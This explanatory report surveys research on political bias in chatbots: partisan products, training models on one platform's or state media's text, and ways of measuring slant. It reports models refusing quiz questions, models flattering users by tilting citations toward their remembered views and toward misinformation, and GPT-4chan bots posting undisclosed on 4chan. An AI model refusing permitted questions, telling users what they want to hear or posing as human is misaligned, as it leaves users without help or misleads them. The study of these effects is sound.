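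Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) compared Truth Search with Perplexity's public website on seven questions, including who won the 2020 election and whether a new "Naked Gun" film was any good. Most of the answers were similar, but the two versions shared no sources. FoxNews.com was the most common or only source for all seven of Truth Search's answers, while the public site drew on Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and others. Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social would have set up any limit on sources. Truth Social's announcement, from Trump Media (2025), mentioned no such limit. A Perplexity executive promised "transparent citations" in the announcement, but users could see only the citations and not the rule that selected them.

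So although a social platform runs each product, neither is known to use a model trained on only one platform. Both show what a platform's owner can do with someone else's model, though it is unclear whether Arya uses one.

### What Brookings found

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a 2025 test of Arya, Truth Search and five mainstream chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. The researchers used two quizzes. The 62-question Political Compass gives separate economic and social scores, and Pew Research Center's 16-question typology quiz sorts people into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question in a new chat, collected three responses and entered the most frequent one. If a chatbot refused, they told it up to five times to choose one of the options.

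| Chatbot | Political Compass | Pew quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Arya | Most conservative of the seven on both scores | "Faith and flag conservative" |
| Truth Search | Liberal on both scores | "Outsider left" |
| Grok | Further right than in earlier tests | "Establishment liberal" |

The other mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered. Gemini consistently refused, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version. Asked in the Pew quiz to rate the two parties out of 100, nearly every chatbot gave both 50 or declined, but Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

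Arya's conservatism was unreliable, though. Its three responses differed on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly". Brookings attributes Arya's politics to fine-tuning, but a system prompt could have had much the same effect. The conservatism may also depend on the kind of test. Schaul later found that when Arya wrote short answers in its own words, it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

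The only sources Truth Search cited were a handful of conservative outlets, yet its quiz answers still placed it on the left. Brookings thinks this is because the company changed little except the sources. Many of the articles it cited had nothing to do with the question. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, Truth Search cited one article on the subject, along with others on education, Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party. The quiz therefore provides little evidence of how it would answer if its sources contained relevant opinions, but it does suggest that restricting the sources a model retrieves is a weak way to change its politics.

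Both quizzes are forced-choice tests, and Brookings accepts that they oversimplify political beliefs and don't capture long conversations. The results still raise a problem for the idea of a market in partisan models. A conservative who chose Truth Search for its politics would have received fairly liberal answers with conservative links, and could not have known this from the product's name.

Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" showing a model's economic and social leanings separately, along with possible causes such as its training data. Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, also wants companies to be clear about their systems' values, "so that when we are using them we know what we are using" (quoted in Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). A label for a model trained on one platform would be easy to write and quite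 informative. It would not make the model harmless, because Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias.

### Would partisan models divide people further?

Brookings opposes building more conservative alternatives because they would "further polarize an already siloed information ecosystem". People who already read different news would also get different explanations of it. Models each trained on a single platform could make this worse, since each would repeat the habits of a platform its users already read every day.

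Experiments with partisan chatbots are more encouraging. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Americans talked for five minutes with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party, and were told to learn how such people think about immigration. A control group talked with a chatbot about whether cats or dogs are better. As the title states, talking with the partisan chatbot reduced hostility. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that partisan chatbots could reduce polarisation when they defied people's expectations of partisans.

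In both experiments, the researchers told the chatbots to be polite and decided which one each participant would talk to. In a market, people choose their own chatbot and may never choose one that takes the opposing side. The results therefore support steerable models, which can argue the other side on request, more than they support a separate chatbot for each party. They also suggest that a model trained on one platform could serve as a guide to how the other side talks, provided the insults are removed.

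Another experiment, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), had two chatbots with different political leanings discuss true and false headlines with Americans. Whether people saw the chatbot as sharing their politics made little difference to how effective its fact-checking was. The researchers gave the chatbots different news outlets but required both to consult independent fact-checkers such as Snopes, so both were nearly always right about the headlines. Partisan chatbots might do little damage to agreement about facts if they all had to consult such fact-checkers, but nothing obliges a platform's owner to require this.

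Demand for partisan chatbots may also be limited. Schaul reports a survey in which people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party. But Fisher and colleagues cite other studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their views.

### When steering becomes flattery

A model that adapts to its user can end up telling people what they want to hear. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, measured this in chatbots that remember things about their users. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. The search results stayed the same, and only the remembered facts about the user changed.

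If the memory recorded that the user liked a certain publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted citations to the right, as did a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media. The memory about distrust also increased citations of sources carrying misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points, though the effect varied a lot between models.

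None of these simulated users had asked for a partisan answer. The main difference is that the café owner asked for a speech against a higher minimum wage, so she knows it is one-sided. If she later asks how many jobs a rise would eliminate, she probably wants the same evidence that the trade unionist would get. Developers could limit the problem by steering the model toward a viewpoint only when a user asks for it, and by answering factual questions neutrally for everyone. Sorensen and colleagues also accept that developers should rule out some perspectives, such as those built on hate speech.

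These rules would be harder to follow with a model trained on one platform, because it would have little besides that platform's posts to draw on once the user stopped asking for a particular side's view.

### Showing both sides of everything

Balance also has critics. Fisher and colleagues note that silence or inaction can help the stronger side. If a chatbot leaves everyone undecided about the minimum wage, the current rate stays, which suits the people who wanted no change. Budak told the Washington Post that neutrality is only one value among several, and that she worries more about harm to people who are already vulnerable. But somebody must then decide who is vulnerable, and both a dishwasher on the minimum wage and the owner of a café that is about to close have a good claim.

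Giving both sides can also make a settled matter look open. In the Washington Post's test, Gemini gave arguments for and against using the American military to conquer territory for its resources, and no other model argued for conquest. When Fisher and colleagues asked for opinions on rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several views 69% of the time, though the researchers thought a direct answer was appropriate.

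Pluralists reply that balance applies only to open questions. Fisher and colleagues would have a chatbot directly answer a question about where to vote, refuse a seriously harmful request, and present a range of views only on matters of opinion. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, which are those that have conclusive evidence or that an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds agree with. They also suggest stating how much support each view has, though they say models are poor at this.

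Under their definition, however, an answer can count as reasonable merely because many people agree with it, so a popular falsehood might qualify unless the developer checks the evidence first. If a rumour about wages spreads widely on X, the training data for a model trained on X will include thousands of posts repeating it and perhaps a few dozen disputing it, but those numbers don't show whether the rumour is true.

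## How much politics passes from training text into a model

Critics and defenders of one-platform models both make assumptions about how strongly training text shapes a model's politics. Researchers can test these assumptions better by training copies of the same model on different text and comparing their answers than by comparing existing chatbots, which differ in much more than their training text.

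Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most researchers take a model already trained on broad text and continue its pretraining on the posts or articles they want to study. (Rozado's RightWingGPT was a similar experiment but started from a finished chatbot.) In these studies, the model usually moves towards the politics of the new text, but the size of the shift differs between studies.

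### News articles and Reddit posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, collected six sets of text of about the same size. Three were news articles, one each of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning, and three were Reddit posts, one each from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning communities. After removing posts that a classifier marked as hateful, they continued pretraining two small models on each set: GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words and cannot hold a conversation.

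The researchers then placed each copy on the Political Compass. They gave RoBERTa each of the test's 62 statements, followed by "I ___ with this statement", and compared the probability it assigned to words such as "agree" and "endorse" with that for words such as "disagree" and "refute". GPT-2 generated replies, and another program classified whether they agreed with the statement. The social and economic scores each run from −10 to 10, with liberal or left-wing positions at the negative end.

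Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right, but most of the shifts were small. The most striking shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.90.

The 1.60 figure cannot be a plain average of the sizes of the shifts from the three Reddit sets, because the 6-point shift alone would make that average at least 2. If shifts to the left and right partly cancelled out, the typical shift was larger than 1.60.

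Feng and colleagues suspect that Reddit had its largest effect on social values because people on social media argue more about "culture wars" than about economics. A model trained on one platform might therefore be clearly slanted on abortion but much less on taxes.

Defenders can also point out that training RoBERTa on more partisan text, and for more passes through it, did not push its scores towards the extremes, and its economic score stayed near the centre. But when the researchers split each set of text at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump first took office, most models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre. A developer's choice of years could therefore affect how partisan a model becomes, as well as which side it favours.

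A model's politics can also affect tasks that don't involve giving an opinion. Feng and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa to spot false political claims. The copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 86.0%, compared with 88.8% for the original model. Left-trained copies were stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets, and right-trained copies were stricter with those from left-leaning outlets. Combining the copies' judgements raised the score to 90.9%. This gives some support to building one system from several community models, although sorting claims is much easier than explaining a political view.

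### Models trained on each party's tweets

Some of the models in *COMMUNITYLM* by Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) were true one-platform models, trained only on tweets. The researchers collected about 4.76 million tweets from committed supporters of each American party, identifying the supporters by which politicians they followed. For each party, they trained one copy of a small GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) from scratch and continued training another that had already learned from the web.

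The two parties' models differed noticeably. The researchers gave the web-trained copies the opening "Dr. Fauci is a", about the American government's infectious disease expert. The Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero", at 10.4%. The Republican model's was "liar", at 3.0%, but "hero" was also among its top choices, at 2.1%.

In a larger test, each model completed 1,000 sentences about each of 30 people and groups, such as Joe Biden, labour unions and big business. A program scored the tone of the sentences, and the researchers used the scores to predict which party liked each person or group more. They checked the predictions against a national survey from April 2020. Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30, so someone who always guessed "Democrats" would be right 70% of the time. The table shows each method's result using the wording that worked best for it.

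| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always guess "Democrats" | 70% |
| Score the tone of real tweets containing the name | 93% |
| One model per party, trained on the web and then on tweets | 97% |
| One model per party, trained only on tweets | 91% |
| Original GPT-2, told which party to speak for | 77% |
| GPT-3 Curie, a larger model, told which party to speak for | 93% |
| One model trained on the web and then on both parties' tweets | 53% |
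| One model trained only on both parties' tweets | 55% |

A model trained only on tweets learned most of a party's likes and dislikes. Starting from GPT-2, which was trained on web text, helped, probably because it had already learned who the people were. But the 97% partly reflects copying, since Jiang and colleagues found about two thirds of their best models' sentences in the training tweets.

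The models trained on both parties' tweets are the closest to a model trained on a real platform, where the two sides post together. The researchers prompted these models to represent one side by starting sentences with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". The predictions were about as accurate as a coin toss. Jiang and colleagues suspect that mixing the tweets cancelled out the sentiment the models would otherwise have learned.

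This counts against the argument that a model trained on a whole platform can learn who says what and then speak for either side. These models could not do so, even though half their tweets came from each party. One likely reason is that people seldom announce their party in a tweet, so the opening gave the models little useful information. GPT-3 Curie did much better with the same openings, but it was larger and had learned from broader text, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. A larger model trained on one platform might still be able to speak for either side.

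The separate party models also picked up preferences more typical of Twitter than of either party. Both generated favorable text about Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. But Democrats in the survey gave him an average of 49 out of 100, the lowest rating of any Democratic politician on the list, and Republicans gave him 29. A model may reproduce most of a party's views accurately and still reflect preferences particular to the party's members on one platform.

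### "We are" and "They are"

Partisan tweets can also make a model more hostile. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) reused Jiang and colleagues' tweets to further train 12 models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They had each model write sentences beginning with "We are" and "They are", then used another program to classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

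Before this training, the odds that a "they" sentence was negative were 1.82 times the odds for a "we" sentence. Afterwards they were 6.5 times as high. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not, so these figures are easy to misread. Suppose that 20% of "we" sentences are negative, which is odds of 0.25. Then:

before: 0.25 × 1.82 = 0.46, or 31% of "they" sentences

after: 0.25 × 6.5 = 1.63, or 62% of "they" sentences

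Praise for "us" also grew, from 1.86 to 4.61 times the odds for "them", but less than hostility did. One Republican model produced the sentence "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." Because "they" can refer to anyone, the test measures a general dislike of outsiders and only indirectly measures contempt for the other party. The tweets also came from committed partisans, who are probably angrier than a platform's average user.

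Four of the models, all from the BLOOMZ family, had already gone through post-training, and their output had shown no clear hostility towards "them". After training on the partisan tweets, their output became hostile too. A company that regularly trained a finished chatbot on new posts might therefore have to repeat the post-training.

Hu and colleagues also tested filtering by training GPT-2 again with some or all of the positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" removed. Removing half of them made little difference, but removing all of both kinds brought the two biases down to about the original model's level or lower. Because only the training text changed, this is good evidence that those sentences caused the bias. The result also supports the defenders' case, since the filter was simple. But the filter would delete "They are closing our hospital" along with the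 insults, and it doesn't balance the arguments that remain.

### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan is the closest thing to a large one-platform model that the public could try. The AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released it in June 2022. He took GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it on one pass through three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The data contained over 134 million posts, according to *Automated Trolling*. The board's users often post racist, antisemitic and misogynistic messages.

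Kilcher thought the model captured the board's offensiveness, trolling and "deep distrust of any information whatsoever". The Gradient (2022) reported that, without telling anyone, he had bots use it to write more than 30,000 posts on /pol/ in a few days. Users soon worked out that a bot was involved, mainly because it posted so often. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, later blocked access, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times.

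One pass through /pol/'s posts was therefore enough to make a broadly trained model write like the board's users. However, /pol/ is far more extreme than X or Reddit as a whole, and Kilcher was trying to imitate it. He also did not put the model through post-training, so GPT-4chan does not show whether post-training would have stopped it from writing this way.

GPT-4chan's best-known test result seems encouraging for models trained on one platform. Writing as ykilcher on the model's documentation page, *GPT-4chan*, Kilcher reported that it significantly outperformed GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions.

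The Gradient explained why GPT-4chan's truthfulness score means little. On the multiple-choice version of the test, GPT-J and GPT-3 did worse than random guessing because they had learned the misconceptions it covers. GPT-4chan also did worse than random, but by a smaller margin. Its extra training had probably made it forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly, and training it on meaningless strings of characters might have raised its score further. GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers, but the test counts an irrelevant answer as truthful if it contains no false statement, so a model can score well by changing the subject.

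### Popular posts and weaker reasoning

A model trained on one platform could also fail people of every political view if that training made it less capable. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether low-quality posts from X have this effect. The study used four open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, all already post-trained.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. The first was based on popularity and length. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while the comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no likes, replies or shares. For the second, they used an OpenAI model to separate shallow or attention-seeking posts from better ones. After training the models on the posts, they briefly trained each model in the same way to follow instructions. The table shows the results for Meta's Llama 3 8B, using the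 first definition.

| Posts used for extra training | Science questions | Finding common words in a long text | Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 91.8 | 61.4 |
| All long and ignored | 72.1 | 83.7 | 68.0 |
| Half of each | 69.3 | 61.8 | 89.0 |
| All short and popular | 57.2 | 52.3 | 88.8 |

The science score fell steadily as the share of junk rose. Xing and colleagues found that the models increasingly skipped steps in their reasoning. That would hurt the trade unionist and the café owner equally, since both want a speech with a coherent argument. More instruction training and cleaner text repaired only some of the damage.

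Posts from X were not harmful in themselves. When the OpenAI model chose the better posts, the science score after training was 76.6, almost the same as before. How posts are chosen therefore matters a great deal, and popularity seems to be a bad guide to quality. However, only about 1% of the posts in the collection had more than 100 tokens, so a developer who wanted long posts would have few to choose from.

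The safety results are harder to interpret. Even the better posts raised the risk score to 83.8, so some of the damage probably came from retraining a finished model, whatever the text. The study also did not measure political slant, and it provides little evidence about the effect of mixing posts into a huge collection at the start of training instead of adding them at the end.

### Chinese state media in large chatbots

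The strongest recent evidence about large commercial models concerns governments, not social platforms. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced Chinese state media from the web into training datasets, then looked for its effects in chatbots' answers.

Researchers started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection built from Common Crawl, for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million pages matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia.

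The share was much higher for political subjects. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched. State media supplied little of the training text but a large part of the text on politics, as X did in the earlier example with invented figures. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of the material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries (2026)* has since extended the search for state media in training collections to 136 countries and 114 languages.

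Companies do not publish the training text of their commercial models, so the researchers looked for traces of it by giving several models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. Each model completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This suggests that the models had seen the state text in training.

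Waight and colleagues measured the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had been trained on little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news with similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same English post-training. They asked each copy, in Chinese, 144 questions about China, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a copy without the extra Chinese text.

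After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also shifted its answers in the government's favour, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model without the extra text answered yes, as did the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

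All three kinds of text were in Chinese, so comparing them suggests that the scripted content did more than teach the model Chinese. The lean also remained after post-training, which supports the critics' third premise, although this post-training was general and not aimed at correcting political slant. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

The researchers could not retrain commercial chatbots, so they compared the answers that chatbots gave in different languages. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them could not tell which language each had been written in. The judges found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

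When a model judged the answers, larger chatbots showed a bigger gap than smaller ones from the same company. The answer to the question in Chinese was more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. For Claude, it was 68.8% for Sonnet and 88.2% for Opus. These models are now old, but UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that the researchers found the same patterns in the latest models at the time of publication.

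In the last part of the study, the researchers asked four chatbots about 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked about each country in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government and institutions compared with the English answers.

This result is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. People there may avoid criticising the government online even without guidance from a state newspaper, and some governments may simply be popular. The researchers ruled out some explanations. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it does not come from some languages sounding more positive about everything. The pattern also held when they used Spanish or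 Chinese for comparison instead of English. The main evidence for a causal effect is still the Llama experiment.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence a model most when it produces a large amount of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. X and Reddit produce a large amount of text, but their users do not follow a script, and English is the most common language in training data. In a broad collection, English posts would probably have a weaker effect than scripted Chinese news. A one-platform model is different because the posts make up most of its training text.

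### What applies to current models

The direction of the effect probably generalizes to other models. The effect appeared in models with 124 million to 13 billion parameters, on several kinds of test and in more than one language, and the evidence from commercial chatbots doesn't suggest that it disappears in larger models. The size of the effect is much harder to generalize, for three reasons.

Most of these experiments added the partisan text after all the other training text. Waight and colleagues point out that models tend to be influenced more by the text they are trained on last, so this order exaggerates the partisan text's effect compared with mixing it in from the start. But the experiments also understate the effect, because their models began with broad knowledge of other views, which a one-platform model would lack. Nobody knows which error is larger.

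The experiments also mostly used text that researchers had already sorted by side. On a real platform, the sides are mixed. Törnberg's estimate for X in 2024 implies about 58 Republican posts for every 42 Democratic ones, a lead of 16 percentage points, whereas Feng and colleagues' partisan sets each came from one side. If the effect shrank in proportion, even the 6-point shift in RoBERTa's social score would become:

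6 × 0.16 ≈ 1 point on a 20-point scale

No one has shown that a model's political slant is proportional to the slant of its training text, and even a small shift can matter. If a model only slightly favors one answer over another, a small shift can make it give the other nearly every time.

The third reason is post-training. Jiang and colleagues did none, and Waight and colleagues used general instruction-following training. Leading companies do far more, and some train specifically for political balance. Phan and colleagues, however, did not try their consistency training on a model trained on one platform.

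To test this directly, researchers could train two models of the same size from scratch, one on a single platform's posts and the other on broad text, and give both the same post-training. They could then compare the models' default answers, their speeches for each side, and whether people on each side recognised their own views. No published study appears to have done this with models large enough to make useful chatbots. Waight and colleagues say that training many large models on different mixes of text is prohibitively expensive. Small models would be affordable, since Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on a consumer graphics card, but models of that size could not write the speeches.

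## How political slant in chatbots is measured, and what recent tests found

People who disagree about whether a chatbot leans left often rely on tests that measure different things. Some tests record which opinions a model picks from a list. Others count the arguments in its answers, record which way readers think the answers lean, or check whether people on opposite sides get equally good help. A chatbot can do well on one test and badly on another because the tests reflect different ideas of what it means to serve everyone.

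| Method | What testers look at | What it can tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Political quiz | Which fixed answers the model picks | Whether it leans by default |
| Comparison with opinion polls | Whose opinions the model's answers resemble | Whether it leans by default |
| Ratings by readers | Which way people think an answer leans | Whether it leans by default |
| Counting arguments | Whether an answer gives left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both | Whether it leans by default |
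| Paired prompts | How well the model handles matching requests from opposite sides | Whether it is even-handed |
| Marking against written rules | Faults such as volunteering opinions or dismissing the user's view | Mostly whether it leans by default |
| Pressure over several turns | Whether the model takes a side when a user pushes | Whether its default answer holds |

None of these methods directly tests whether people on each side find their own view stated fairly, in terms they would accept.

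### Quizzes and opinion polls

A political quiz turns a model's choices from a fixed set of answers into a position on one or more scales. In a simple version, each left-wing choice adds a point, each right-wing choice subtracts one, and the scorer divides the total by the number of statements. The result depends on which statements the quiz's writers picked. Suppose a quiz has ten statements that most people agree with, six of them left-wing proposals and four right-wing. A model that always sides with the majority would score:

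(6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2 to the left

A quiz with the opposite mix would put the same model equally far to the right. Rozado calls such effects "calibration biases" and thinks every test of this kind has them.

Using several quizzes makes the result depend less on one set of question writers. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) placed 26 models on the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8 Values. But adding quizzes doesn't solve the problem of format. Tam's Llama model gave balanced answers when it could write freely, and Brookings found that Gemini and Claude repeatedly refused to answer quiz questions. A tester who presses a model that refuses to answer until it picks an option learns something about its leanings, but few users would see that choice.

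Opinion polls provide a midpoint that does not depend on a quiz writer. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues that compares models' leanings with public opinion. One simple measure of the difference is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of percentages. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the public favours a higher minimum wage and 40% opposes it, while a model favours it in 95% of its answers:

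difference = ½ × (|0.95 − 0.60| + |0.05 − 0.40|) = 0.35

If 90% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans favour a rise, the same model is 0.05 away from the Democrats and 0.65 from the Republicans. Researchers can therefore use a poll to find out whose opinions a model expresses. Santurkar said some models often express "the dominant viewpoint of certain groups" and underrepresent other people.

Comparing a chatbot's answers with opinion polls works poorly if the chatbot declines to give opinions. A perfect match may not be desirable either, because a model that copied public opinion would also copy the public's factual mistakes.

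### What readers see

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford measured slant by asking ordinary readers to judge it. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The readers compared answers in pairs and made about 180,000 judgements.

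On 18 of the 30 questions, readers from both parties thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Readers saw the strongest left lean in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. They saw the second-strongest in models from xAI, the Musk company behind Grok. The ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

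The most convincing part of the study is that Republicans and Democrats both saw a left lean. Partisans can mistake a balanced answer for one that favours the other side. That might have explained the result if only Republicans had seen the lean, but it would not explain why Democrats saw it too. An average over all readers would have been less informative. If Republicans placed an answer two points to the left and Democrats two points to the right, the average would be zero even though nobody had found the answer neutral.

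One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolishing it "promotes fairness", and left out victims' families and the possible deterrent effect. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning. The researchers then told models to be neutral, and a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states disagree. Readers found the neutral answers less biased and better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. People in this survey preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party.

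OpenAI responded to the study by stressing its efforts to be neutral. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the researchers replied that they were measuring how users perceive a model's default slant, not judging the companies' motives. That is a fair defence, but the method is limited because, as Hall accepts, a correct answer may not look neutral and a neutral-looking one may be wrong. A company that trained a chatbot only to seem neutral to users might teach it to hedge about established facts.

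Readers also cannot notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. If a model trained on one platform left out the point that a single national minimum wage is hardest on poor regions, most readers would probably still call its answer balanced. Researchers could catch more of these omissions with a small change to the method, showing the model's summary of the case against a higher minimum wage only to people who oppose one and asking whether it gives their reasons.

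Surveys of this size are expensive to repeat for every new model. Hall suggested that companies could regularly survey small groups and train AI models to predict the groups' ratings, but in 2025 he thought the predictions were not yet accurate enough. He also pointed out in *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration's demand for unbiased AI did not yet come with guidance on how to measure bias. Reader ratings could provide a measure, but officials would still have to decide how much slant to allow.

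### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post put Westwood and colleagues' questions to six newer models. Schaul explains that the Post kept the researchers' instructions, which were to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person and omit a title, but lowered the word limit to 30. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The table converts the percentages in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* into numbers of questions.

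| Model | Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | Questions out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 21 |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 2 |

GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and creating a single-payer health system. It gave only one purely right-leaning answer. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers were purely left-leaning. Small differences in the table mean little because each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and only one question separates Claude from Grok.

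The Post also asked every question five times and used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to sort the repeated answers. The model's sorting matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. The share of answers in each category stayed fairly stable, so the results do not depend on a single set of answers.

DeepSeek's results show the risk of comparing tests that use different methods. Readers had rated the company's models as close to neutral, but a year later, 70% of its newer model's answers gave only the left's arguments. Besides the change of model, the answers were shorter, and a reporter checked them for arguments, whereas the readers had judged the overall impression. The published results don't show which change mattered most.

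OpenAI and Google both said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room to give context. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, reports a rerun that helps settle the dispute. Its writer got results similar to the Post's for GPT-5.5 under the Post's instructions, and found that 38.0% of Claude's answers were purely left-leaning. The writer then removed parts of the set-up one by one.

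| Set-up | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's original test | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Rerun without the instructions or the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The rerun suggests that the Post reported its results accurately, even though OpenAI's attempt to reproduce them failed. It also supports Anthropic's objection, because both models gave far more balanced answers when they could write more. The writer suspects that the word "essay", which appeared in an instruction not to give the essay a title, led the models to argue for one side, but the differences between wordings were within the margin of error.

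The fringe questions are harder to judge. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. A model that says no is marked as left-leaning, although most Republicans would probably say no too, and Gemini's argument for conquest counts as balance. The rerun kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. That rule makes sense for measuring slant between the two parties, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a chatbot serves everyone, because it drops questions on which one side's position has little support even within its own party.

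The Decoder raises a related problem with dividing answers into left and right. On some of the Post's topics, right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or basic rights, so a chatbot could score better by presenting a false claim as a serious alternative. The labels can also change over time. Scepticism about tariffs now counts as left-leaning, though many Republicans held that view before Trump.

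An answer can also mention both sides and still favor one. In the rerun, two other AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, graded the 95 answers left in the last set-up by a stricter standard. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, even though most of them gave the right's arguments substantial attention, and in 29.5% of Claude's. The Post's method exaggerated how often these models omit one side, but their answers still leaned left, especially GPT-5.5's.

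### Matching requests from opposite sides

Testers use paired prompts to request a model's help with the same topic from two opposing positions, as in the trade unionist's and the café owner's requests for speeches. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test with 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. A grading model checks whether the two responses are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. A pair scores poorly if one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points.

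| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Grok's own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Claude's own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Claude's own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Llama's own |

Anthropic regards the first four models as similar. The rest of the comparison is less fair because the models had different system prompts. Claude was instructed to be even-handed and GPT-5 was not, so the instructions may explain some of the gap between them. Gemini, however, came first without such instructions.

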